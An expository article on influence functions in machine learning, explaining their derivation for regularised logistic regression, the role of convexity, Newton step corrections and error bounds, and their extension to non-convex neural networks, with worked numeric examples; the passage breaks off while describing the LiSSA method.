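# How influence estimates derived for convex logistic regression carry over to non-convex deep networks

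## Influence estimates and retraining without a training example

An influence estimate predicts how a trained model would behave if one example had been missing from its training data. The formula for it needs only the existing model, so there is no need to train a second one. The formula grew out of the robust statistics of the 1970s. Its derivation relies on properties that models such as regularised logistic regression have but deep neural networks lack. Researchers have nevertheless applied it to deep networks since 2017, and they have disagreed about what the results mean.

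*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the formula into machine learning, gives an example of why such a prediction is useful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression (a model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability) on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They had first removed most of the young children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. The model then misjudged many children in the test data. Its weights did little to explain these errors, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence estimates for one misjudged child ranked the four children in the training data highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list.

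### Loss, slope and curvature

Let θ be the list of a model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts the label of an example z. The training loss is the average of L over all n training examples, including any penalty on large parameters. A loss with such a penalty is called regularised. The goal of training is to find the θ that minimises the training loss, and θ̂ denotes the parameters that training produces.

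The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the individual examples are usually not zero, but they cancel out, so their average is zero.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, meaning how quickly its slopes change as the parameters change. With one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, large for a narrow bowl and small for a shallow one. With many parameters, it has a set of perpendicular directions, and the curvature along each is called an eigenvalue. If any eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian is singular, meaning it has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by zero.

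The shape of a training loss determines how many minima it has and how curved it is at each one. This shape is easiest to picture when there is a single parameter and the loss is drawn as a curve.

- The curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. A cup is convex, and so is a trough with a flat floor, where every point of the floor is a minimum. A convex curve may also have no minimum at all: Davenport (2021), in a set of course notes, gives e^(−x), which slopes downwards for ever.
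- It is strictly convex if the connecting line stays above the curve everywhere between its two ends. That rules out flat floors and leaves at most one minimum. The curvature can still vanish at a point. The online notes *Basics of convex functions* list x⁴ as a strictly convex function that fails the next, stronger condition; its only minimum is at zero, and its second derivative there is zero too.
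- It is strongly convex if the curvature stays above some fixed positive number everywhere, as it does for x². Such a curve has exactly one minimum, and its Hessian always has an inverse.

### Retraining without the example

Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of one training example directly, by deleting the example, training again on the other n − 1, and subtracting the old test loss from the new one. Most studies treat this difference as the ground truth for influence estimates.

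Retraining without a training example can start from the original initialisation (cold-start) or from the parameters already trained (warm-start). As Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, the choice makes no difference when the loss is strongly convex, because both runs end at the same single minimum. If the loss is quadratic but shaped like a trough with a flat floor, gradient descent (training by repeated small steps downhill) ends at the minimum nearest its starting point, so the two runs can finish in different places even with identical data. An influence estimate is based only on the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, so warm-start retraining is its more natural counterpart.

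Either way, a complete ground truth requires one training run per example. Koh and Liang also used MNIST, with 55,000 training images of handwritten digits, which would have taken 55,000 further runs. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call one retraining per example infeasible for large language models. Their own study scored samples of five million sentences. In practice, researchers retrain for a handful of examples and compare the results with the estimates. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, for each model they studied. When a paper reports how well estimates and retraining agree, the result may therefore rest on very few examples.

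### From a small change of weight to full removal

Influence estimates treat the removal of a training example as a gradual change. Every example starts with a weight of 1 in the training loss, and deleting an example amounts to setting its weight to 0. The loss can also be minimised with a weight in between, such as 0.9 or 0.35. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) sets the problem up in this way. The trained parameters are then a function of the weight of the example being removed, called the response function.

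The slope of the response function at full weight is the rate at which the parameters change as an example's weight begins to drop. An influence estimate extrapolates linearly from that slope to weight zero. Each example contributes only 1/n of the average loss, so removing one is a small change when n is large, and the linear estimate has a fair chance of being close to the parameters that retraining would produce.

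Under the right conditions, which the derivation makes precise, the slope has a closed form. The predicted change in the loss on a test example z_test when z leaves the training set is

influence estimate = (1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters and ᵀ means that the test gradient enters as a row, so that the product is a single number. A positive value means that removal raises the test loss, so the example was helping. A negative value means that the test prediction would have been better without it.

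The formula is easier to follow from right to left. The training gradient is the pull of z on the parameters, which the other examples balance until z is removed. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, and so has almost no influence. The inverse Hessian converts the missing pull into a movement of the parameters, which is much larger in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply. The test gradient converts that movement into a change in test loss, and 1/n is the weight removed with z.

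The inverse Hessian is the factor in the influence estimate that takes the most computation. Koh and Liang tried leaving it out for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then came out as helpful, and every image with the other label as harmful. No pixel has a negative value, so without the inverse Hessian the sign of the estimate depends only on whether the labels match. With the inverse Hessian included, many images of the same digit turned out to be harmful.

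The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, about 61 million for the MNIST logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. Inverting it is infeasible for a large network, so Koh and Liang never form it. For each test example, they use an iterative method to approximate one inverse Hessian-vector product, H⁻¹ times the test gradient, and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example.

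Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example, so their influence has the opposite sign from the estimate above and no factor of 1/n. Sindlinger and colleagues use the same sign as above but also omit the 1/n.

A toy example of the formula uses a model that predicts the same number θ for every input, with half the squared error as the loss. The training values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20. The training loss is lowest at their mean, θ = 8, and the Hessian is 1. The test example has the value 4.

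| Value removed | Influence estimate | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −9.6 | −7.5 |

The estimates all have the right sign and are in the right order, but their sizes are off for two reasons. First, the response function is curved, and the formula approximates it with a straight line. Removing the 20 moves the mean from 8 to 5, a change of −3, but the linear estimate is −2.4 because the formula still uses the curvature of all five examples after one has been removed. With 5,000 values instead of five, this shortfall would be one part in 5,000. Second, the formula also treats the test loss as linear, which makes the last estimate too large instead of too small.

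The accuracy of influence estimates depends on the number of examples per parameter, so having many examples is not enough in general. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that even in logistic regression, influence estimates often understate the effect of removing examples when there are about as many parameters as examples, or more.

### Origin in robust statistics

The idea of slightly reducing an observation's weight goes back to *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum. The ordinary jackknife omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate, and uses the spread of the results to gauge the estimate's variance. Jaeckel gave each observation slightly less weight instead of omitting it, and took the limit as the reduction shrinks to zero. One of the memorandum's worked cases, an estimate defined as the root of an equation, already contains the influence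 formula for a single parameter, which is the gradient of one example divided by the average curvature.

In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied the influence curve, described in the abstract as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", and used it to examine how much small disturbances in the data can distort an estimate. The name "influence function" comes from this line of work.

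*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) gave analysts a way to find the data points that most affect a fitted linear regression. Cook measured how far the coefficients move when one point is deleted, and showed that in linear regression a single fit gives the exact answer for every point, so the analyst doesn't have to run n + 1 regressions. In one of Cook's examples, which used employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the model fitted 1956 worst, but deleting 1951 moved the coefficients most. A badly fitted point has little influence if the rest of the data tightly constrain the coefficients, and the inverse Hessian accounts for this in the general formula. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) extended the treatment to groups of cases.

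### Measuring agreement with retraining

To test influence estimates, researchers compute them for a set of training examples, retrain the model without each example in turn, and compare the estimated effects with the actual ones. They usually report a correlation. Two kinds are common, and both range from −1 to 1.

Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points of a scatter plot lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks of the values in each column, so it equals 1 when the examples have the same order in both columns. In the table above, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.98, even though the estimate for the first row is a third too small.

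Neither correlation measures whether the predicted effects are the right size. Both would be perfect even if every estimate were exactly ten times too small. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of examples, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training set, from logistic regressions on five datasets. Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the errors in size could be large, mostly because the estimates were too small. If the underestimation is similar across groups, the ranking is preserved. But the paper also constructs cases in which the underestimation varies without limit, so the high rank correlations on these datasets are not guaranteed in general.

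Influence estimates with the wrong magnitudes can still help find mislabelled examples if they rank the examples correctly for inspection, but they can't be used to say how much a prediction would have changed without a given example.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations can also disagree, because one extreme value can change Pearson's a lot but affects Spearman's only through its rank. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with cold-start retraining for a small network trained on MNIST and got a Pearson correlation of −0.55 and a Spearman correlation of 0.01. Taken alone, the Pearson correlation suggests that the estimates are inversely related to the retraining results, while the Spearman correlation suggests that they carry no information about those results.

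### What the formula presupposes

The formula requires the training loss to have a unique minimum. If the loss has several minima, the parameters after removing an example and retraining depend on where retraining starts and how it proceeds.

The influence estimate also needs an invertible Hessian, which a unique minimum does not guarantee. For example, x⁴ has a unique minimum at 0, but its second derivative there is zero. Koh and Liang state their assumption as strict convexity but add that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero, which ensures that H⁻¹ exists. Strong convexity guarantees both a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian.

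The derivation also assumes that training reached the minimum, so it sets the average gradient at θ̂ to zero. If training stopped early, the gradient is not zero, and further training would move the parameters even with no example removed. The change after retraining therefore combines the effect of the missing example with the effect of the extra steps.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all these conditions once training has converged. Neural networks usually meet none of them. With more parameters than examples, they have many equally good minima, their Hessians are often singular or have negative eigenvalues, and developers rarely train them to convergence.

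## What convexity guarantees in logistic regression

For logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, the influence formula has a short derivation in which every step holds. The derivation shows where convexity is used, but leaves open how far the estimate can be from the result of retraining.

### Deriving the formula

Let J(θ) be the training loss, meaning the average loss over the n examples plus any penalty. Taking weight ε away from one example z turns it into

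J(θ) − ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 every example counts in full. At ε = 1/n the example z is gone, while the other examples and the penalty keep their weights. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this loss. This is the response function, written in terms of the missing weight. Koh and Liang find its slope with a Taylor expansion, and Bae and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which makes the assumptions easier to see:

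1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every ε. At ε = 0 this says that ∇J(θ̂) = 0, which is true only if training has converged.
2. The implicit function theorem concerns a system with as many equations as unknowns that also depends smoothly on one extra number, here ε. Suppose that it has a solution at ε = 0, and that the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the unknowns is invertible there. Then for ε close to zero there is exactly one solution near the original one, and it moves smoothly as ε changes. In this case the unknowns are the parameters and the matrix is the Hessian H, so the step fails if H is singular.
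3. The equation in step 1 holds for all small ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. At ε = 0 that gives H · θ′(0) − ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Extrapolating in a straight line to ε = 1/n gives a parameter change of (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). The product of this change with the test gradient is the influence estimate.

These steps don't require a unique minimum, because the implicit function theorem only describes solutions near θ̂, which can be one of many local minima. Uniqueness matters when a researcher compares the result with retraining. If the loss has several minima, θ(ε) may follow one while retraining ends at another. With a strongly convex loss, the minimum is the only point with zero gradient, so any training run on the remaining data that converges must end at θ(1/n).

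The theorem holds only for ε close to zero and gives no bound on how close. If the loss stays strongly convex without z, the curve θ(ε) extends to ε = 1/n, but it can bend along the way.

### The curvature of the logistic loss

In a logistic regression with two classes, the label y is 1 or −1, and the model gives the correct label of an input x the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The usual penalty, L2 regularisation, is (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The loss on one example, its gradient, and the Hessian of the training loss are

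L(z, θ) = log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx))

∇L(z, θ) = −σ(−yθᵀx) · y · x

H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

where pᵢ = σ(θᵀxᵢ) and I is the identity matrix.

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) in the gradient is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, so an example that the model gets badly wrong has a large gradient. When Koh and Liang left this factor out of their estimates for the classifier of 1s and 7s, they greatly overestimated the influence of many training images that had almost none.

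The Hessian of the logistic loss doesn't depend on the labels. Each example adds curvature along its own input xᵢ, weighted by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is always positive, so the loss is convex for any data. It isn't strongly convex, though, because the curvature has no positive lower bound. The weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) approaches zero as predictions become confident. It is 0.25 when θᵀxᵢ is 0, about 0.0066 when θᵀxᵢ is 5, and about 0.000045 when θᵀxᵢ is 10. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that lengthening θ in a fixed direction shrinks the whole Hessian exponentially.

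Some directions can also be completely flat. With fewer examples than features, θ can always move in some direction without changing any prediction on the training data. Models with more than two classes have flat directions whatever the data. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged, and a penalty makes the best weights unique. The ten-class MNIST regression has 784 weights per class, so without a penalty at least 784 of its 7,840 directions are flat.

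### Separable data and the L2 penalty

A dataset is linearly separable if some θ classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying such a θ by larger and larger numbers brings the logistic loss ever closer to zero without reaching it, so the loss has no minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the gradient is never zero, because its dot product with a separating θ is a sum of negative numbers, one from each example.

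Soudry and colleagues show that when gradient descent runs on separable data, the length of the weight vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss falls like one over that number. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only roughly doubles the length of the weight vector. Its direction converges very slowly to that of the separator with the widest margin. The training loss can therefore appear to have converged while the parameters are still changing, and the condition in step 1 of the derivation never holds exactly.

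Separable data are common when there are many features. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, every labelling has some θ that fits it. Dogfish, a standard test set for influence estimates, has 1,800 images of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each.

The L2 penalty solves these problems together. It adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian at every θ, so the curvature is at least λ however confident the predictions are and however few examples there are. For very long weights the penalty outweighs any further gain in fit, so a finite minimum exists. Deleting an example leaves the penalty in place, so the remaining loss is strongly convex too. (Damping adds a similar constant, but only to the Hessian in the formula and not to the loss that training minimised.)

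### A calculation with four examples

Take a logistic regression with a single parameter and four training examples, for which label times input is 1, 1, 2 and −1. Let the penalty be 0.05θ², so that λ = 0.1. The training loss is

J(θ) = ¼ [2 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + log(1 + e^(−2θ)) + log(1 + e^θ)] + 0.05θ²

The first three examples push θ up and the last pushes it down. The minimum is at θ̂ ≈ 0.767, where the Hessian is about 0.408, with 0.308 from the data and 0.1 from the penalty.

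The last example's gradient at θ̂ is σ(0.767) ≈ 0.683, so the influence formula predicts that removing the example will raise θ by 0.683 / (4 × 0.408) ≈ 0.42. Retraining without it raises θ by 0.58, to about 1.348.

Part of the shortfall arises because the formula uses the Hessian of all four examples, which is 0.408 at θ̂. The last example contributes 0.054 of this, so the Hessian without it is 0.354. Dividing by 0.354 instead of 0.408 gives the Newton step estimate.

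| | Change in θ | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 0.418 | 28% |
| Newton step estimate | 0.482 | 17% |
| Retraining | 0.581 | |

The Newton step still falls short of the new minimum because the curvature keeps dropping as θ rises and the predictions become more confident. The curvature at that minimum is 0.241.

The comparison depends on how much weight retraining gives the data relative to the penalty. Here each remaining example keeps its weight of ¼. Averaging the loss over the three remaining examples instead would give the data more weight and move the minimum from 1.35 to 1.51. Anyone who tested influence estimates without accounting for this would mistake the effect of the different weighting for an error in the formula.

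Without a penalty, the loss on the four examples still has a minimum, at θ ≈ 1.05, and the influence formula predicts that removing the last example will raise θ by 0.76. But the other three examples all push θ in the same direction, so they are separable, and retraining on them has no finite solution even though the formula gives a finite estimate.

With the penalty, the answer does exist, and how close the estimate comes to it depends on the size of the change. Suppose the training set holds 100 copies of each example. The objective is just as convex as before, with the same minimum and Hessian, but removing one copy of the last example now takes away 1/400 of the data instead of a quarter. Retraining raises θ by 0.00419 and the formula predicts 0.00418, an error of about 0.3%.

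### The Newton step estimate

The general form of the Newton step estimate for the change in the parameters is

(1/n) · (H − (1/n)∇²L(z, θ̂))⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

where ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on z. It amounts to one step of Newton's method on the remaining data, starting from θ̂: approximate the remaining loss by a quadratic and jump to the minimum of that quadratic. The same expression turns up in Koh and Liang's derivation just before they drop the terms that are small when n is large. If the loss really is quadratic, the Newton step is exact. In the earlier example with the mean of five values, it gives the correct change of −3 where the influence formula gives −2.4.

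When one example leaves a logistic regression, the Newton step is the influence estimate of the parameter change divided by 1 − h, where

h = (1/n) · p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x

Statisticians call h the leverage of the example. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature along x comes from the example itself. In the four-example calculation it is 0.054/0.408 ≈ 0.13, and dividing 0.418 by 1 − 0.13 gives the Newton step of 0.48. The leverages of all the training examples add up to at most the number of parameters, so when examples far outnumber parameters, the typical leverage is tiny and the two estimates are nearly equal. They can differ more when there are fewer examples per parameter, even if n is in the millions.

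The Newton step takes more computation than the influence estimate when there are many removals to evaluate, because it needs a new inverse for each group, while the influence estimate uses the same H every time. The influence estimate for a group is also the sum of the estimates for its members, but Newton step estimates can't be summed this way.

### Removing single examples

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on the ten-class MNIST regression, which they trained with an L2 penalty of 0.01. They picked an arbitrary test image that the model misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest estimates in either direction, and retrained the model, removing one image at a time. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely, and other test images showed the same pattern. The comparison covered less than 1% of the training set,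 but a linear extrapolation can err most where effects are large.

This test met all the conditions in the derivation. The penalty made the minimum unique, each removal took out one of 55,000 training images, and there were seven training images per parameter. The agreement also held when Koh and Liang replaced the exact inverse Hessian-vector product with an approximation that needed less computation, the average of ten runs of 5,000 randomly drawn images each. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

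Convexity isn't enough if the loss has corners, because step 3 of the derivation uses second derivatives. Koh and Liang showed this with a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose loss on an example falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there. With an L2 penalty, its training loss is strongly convex. But the second derivative of the example loss is zero on both sides of the corner, so the Hessian contains only the penalty, and the estimates greatly overstated the effect of removing the 100 most influential images. They then computed the estimates with a slightly rounded version of the loss, keeping the same trained weights. The Pearson correlation with retraining on the original loss was 0.95, and still 0.91 when the rounding was a hundred times as wide.

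### Removing groups

Removing a group of examples is a much larger change than removing one, and it can have an effect that no single removal reveals. If a cluster of similar examples supports a prediction, deleting the whole cluster may change the prediction a lot, even though deleting any one example changes little because the others remain.

In the group-removal study described earlier, Koh and colleagues designed their groups to make influence estimates fail. They assembled about 1,700 groups per dataset. Some contained examples that shared a feature value, some came from clusters of similar inputs or gradients, and some consisted of examples that all had large influence on one test point in the same direction. They used random groups for comparison. They chose each model's L2 penalty by cross-validation.

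Koh and colleagues therefore found the rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 surprising. The estimates tended to be too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Raising the penalty generally raised the correlation. Koh and colleagues also computed the Newton step on four datasets, and it came close to the actual effect, with somewhat larger errors on the hospital data. Most of the underestimation therefore came from using the Hessian of the full data rather than from the shape of the loss farther from the original parameters.

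Groups that arise naturally gave similar results. One dataset contained sentences about chemicals and diseases, labelled by 28 rules that a program had derived from plain-language explanations of why particular sentences were classified as they were. The estimated effects of removing each rule's examples ranked the rules in the same order as the actual effects measured by retraining, a Spearman correlation of 1. In MultiNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences.

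Theory doesn't explain why the ranking is so accurate. For a group made of copies of a single example, Koh and colleagues prove that a Newton step changes the model's output θᵀx_test by an amount between the influence estimate and (1 + σ_max/λ) times that estimate, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty and λ is the penalty strength. At the small values of λ that cross-validation selects, the upper limit is so high that a far worse ranking than the experiments found would still satisfy the bound.

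For groups of different examples, the estimate can also have the wrong sign. For removing one example, the correction multiplies the estimated change by a positive factor, 1/(1 − h), but for a group the correction is a matrix, which can change the direction of the estimate. Koh and colleagues showed this with 120 artificial examples that had 60 features. They selected the pairs of examples for which the influence estimate and the Newton step differed most in direction, then solved for a test point that made the two sets of predictions nearly unrelated. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs. The loss was strongly convex throughout, so convexity doesn't rule out this failure. Because the pairs and test point were chosen to produce it, the result doesn't show that the failure is likely on real data.

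### As many parameters as examples

With enough parameters, removing even one example is a large change. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regressions and similar models in which the numbers of parameters and examples grow together. Assuming normally distributed features and a strongly convex penalty, it proves that the influence estimate approaches 1 − h times the actual change in test loss, where h is the removed example's leverage. Because h differs between examples, the error can affect their ranking as well as the sizes of the estimates. An example with a large effect may appear unimportant because its leverage is high.

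Zou and colleagues simulated models with twice as many parameters as examples. With a weak penalty, the leverages averaged 0.69, so the typical influence estimate captured less than a third of the effect. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.88 for influence estimates, so about 6% of pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.99 or more with a correction for leverage. With a penalty a thousand times as strong, the leverages averaged about 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly. The models had the same number of parameters, but the stronger penalty kept them from using most of those parameters to fit the data.

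Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same pattern on real images, text and audio in 2025. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and compared plain influence estimates with a version that divides each example's estimate by 1 − h before adding them up. The rescaled sums stayed close to the results of retraining, while the plain sums usually underestimated the change. On film reviews with 512 features, the plain estimates were accurate when there were many reviews and got worse as the researchers discarded more of them. On Dogfish, the plain estimates became accurate only under a strong penalty. The underestimation also matters for finding corrupted data. When the researchers planted a mislabelled image in the training set, plain estimates tended to understate how much it had changed the model's prediction for that image.

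Whether one Newton step is accurate enough depends on the purpose. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) consider a company that has to delete a user's data from a model without retraining. The company adds random noise to the corrected parameters to hide any remaining trace of the data, and a larger leftover error requires more noise. When the numbers of parameters and examples are comparable, one Newton step leaves too much error for the noisy model to predict reliably, even if only one example is removed, but two steps are enough. One step is enough to predict the change in a single test loss, which is a less demanding task.

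### Bounds on the error

Proofs that the Newton step is accurate used to require strong convexity everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins summarise the older results in one inequality for the distance between the Newton step and the retrained parameters when k examples are removed:

distance ≤ ½ · C_Lip · C_op³ · k² · C_ℓ²

C_Lip limits how fast the Hessian can change, and C_ℓ is the length of the longest gradient of any example. C_op is one divided by the smallest curvature of the remaining loss over all θ. For logistic regression without a penalty, C_op is infinite because the curvature approaches zero as the weights grow. With a penalty, C_op is finite but usually large, because it depends only on the penalty's curvature, which is usually small. The bound contains the cube of C_op. In the four-example calculation, the bound is about 3.3, while the actual distance between the Newton step and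 the retrained parameter is 0.10.

More data can make the bound worse even though the actual error shrinks. The penalty that gives the best predictions shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that with this penalty, the bound grows like k²n/d².

Their own theorem needs conditions only in the region where the Newton step lands. The Hessian of the remaining loss must change little along the straight path from θ̂ to the end of the step, and the remaining loss must be strongly convex within some radius r of that end point. The proof has two parts:

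- If the Hessian were constant along the path, the gradient would be exactly zero at the end of the Newton step. Since it changes only a little, the gradient there is at most some small number C_h.
- Within the radius, the curvature is at least 1/C_op, where C_op now refers to this region alone. Moving away from the end point in any direction adds an upward slope of at least 1/C_op per unit of distance. Beyond a distance of C_h · C_op, this outweighs the small leftover gradient and the loss can only rise. If that distance is less than r, there must be a minimum inside it.

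When the remaining loss is convex everywhere, this minimum is the retrained model. In the four-example calculation, the conditions hold with r = 0.25, and the theorem guarantees that the retrained parameter is within about 0.21 of the Newton step. This bound is twice the actual distance, while the older bound is more than thirty times the actual distance.

Rubinstein and Hopkins then work out how the errors scale in a simple case, a logistic regression whose features are independent and normally distributed, with k and d both much smaller than √n. For a random set of k examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the average distances between parameter vectors are

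- Newton step to retrained model: kd / n²
- influence estimate to Newton step: (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n²

These are lower limits as well as upper ones, so a better proof could not improve the rates. Whenever the distance between the two estimates is much larger than the Newton step's own error, it is essentially the error of the influence estimate. With a million examples and 100 parameters, the rates come to:

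| Examples removed | Newton step to retrained model | Influence estimate to Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

The Newton step has the clearest advantage when k is much smaller than d, but both methods' errors are tiny compared with the effect they estimate. Removing one example moves the parameters by roughly √d/n, or 10⁻⁵ here. Even the influence estimate is therefore off by only about one part in 10,000, which is roughly d/n, the average leverage.

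For the most damaging choice of k examples, rather than a random one, the rates are (k² + kd)/n² for the Newton step and (k² + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² for the distance between the estimates. If k is much larger than d, the k² term dominates both, and the rates no longer show that the Newton step is more accurate.

Influence estimates have a further problem with large random groups. Removing a tenth of the data at random lowers the data's curvature by about a tenth in every direction, and a sum of single-example estimates doesn't account for this, even when each is corrected for its own leverage. Multiplying the sum by n/(n − k), where k of the n examples are removed, largely corrects the error. In tests on film reviews and on 65,536 artificial examples with 512 features, this doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were both much more accurate than plain influence estimates. The proof doesn't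 cover the artificial data, because the number of features, d, is twice √n. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the rates for random groups to hold for larger k and d with minor changes, but they haven't proved it.

The theorem about the neighbourhood of the Newton step doesn't require the loss to be convex outside that neighbourhood, so in principle it also applies to other models. Without convexity, though, it guarantees only that the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum near the end of the step, and training on that data may end at a different minimum.

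## The first use on a neural network, 2017

Koh and Liang tried the formula on a network that violated two of its conditions. Training had not converged, so the average gradient was not zero, and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. The loss curves downwards in a direction with a negative eigenvalue, so the trained parameters were not even at a local minimum. Here θ̃ denotes these parameters and θ̂ denotes a true minimum.

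### A convex quadratic in place of the loss

Koh and Liang kept the formula and changed the loss. Near θ̃, they replaced the loss on each example z with

L̃(z, θ) = L(z, θ̃) + ∇L(z, θ̃)ᵀ(θ − θ̃) + ½(θ − θ̃)ᵀ(H + λI)(θ − θ̃)

where H is the Hessian of the training loss at θ̃. The first two terms are the example's own loss and slope. The third gives every example the same curvature, that of the whole training loss, plus an extra λ in every direction. This λ is the damping, which they add only if H has negative eigenvalues. If λ is larger than the size of the most negative one, every eigenvalue of H + λI is positive. The substitute loss is then strongly convex, and the inverse exists. With the gradients taken at θ̃, the influence estimate becomes

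(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̃)ᵀ · (H + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̃)

The choice of the damping term λ can matter a lot in directions of negative curvature. If an eigenvalue of the Hessian is −0.5, setting λ to 0.6 raises it to 0.1, and the inverse of the damped Hessian multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 10. Setting λ to 1 raises the eigenvalue to 0.5, and the factor is 2.

Koh and Liang compared damping to L2 regularisation, but the damping term penalises distance from θ̃ instead of distance from zero. They used damping to fix a computational problem, and Bae and colleagues later argued that it also changes what is being estimated.

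### When the estimate follows a Newton step

An appendix to Koh and Liang's paper considers parameters that are close to a local minimum but not at it. Let g be the average gradient there. Removing z and taking one Newton step changes the parameters by approximately

−H⁻¹g + (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̃)

if terms that are small for large n and small g are left out. The first part is progress that training would have made anyway, and it is the same whichever example is missing. The second part is the influence estimate of the parameter change.

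The shared part of the step can be much larger than the part that depends on which example is removed. For a single parameter with H = 0.5, g = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the shared part is −0.02. Removing an example with gradient 2 adds 0.004, and removing one with gradient −1 subtracts 0.002, so the full steps are −0.016 and −0.022. The influence estimates, 0.004 and −0.002, give the correct difference between the two examples, but the first has the wrong sign and the second is far too small.

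A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because adding the same number to every retraining result leaves both Pearson and Spearman correlations unchanged.

The argument only works near a local minimum, where no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative. An undamped Newton step moves towards a maximum in directions where the loss curves downwards. Damping prevents this, but the step is then a Newton step on the substitute loss. Koh and Liang therefore claim only that, near a local minimum, their estimate is correlated with the result of a Newton step.

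### Solving for the inverse Hessian-vector product

Forming and inverting the Hessian H directly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters. Koh and Liang instead used Hessian-vector products, Hv, which give the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Computing Hv for one example takes about as long as computing a gradient. Two methods compute H⁻¹v from these products.

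The first, conjugate gradients, turns the inversion into a minimisation. The function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt has slope Ht − v, which is zero at t = H⁻¹v, so minimising it gives H⁻¹v. The method needs at most p steps for an exact solution and usually far fewer for a good one. However, each step goes through the whole training set, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives this as the reason the method is less common for networks.

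The second method, LiSSA (short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), uses a geometric series. For a number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

The same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range, and the sum can be built up step by step:

r₀ = v, rⱼ = v + (I − H)rⱼ₋₁

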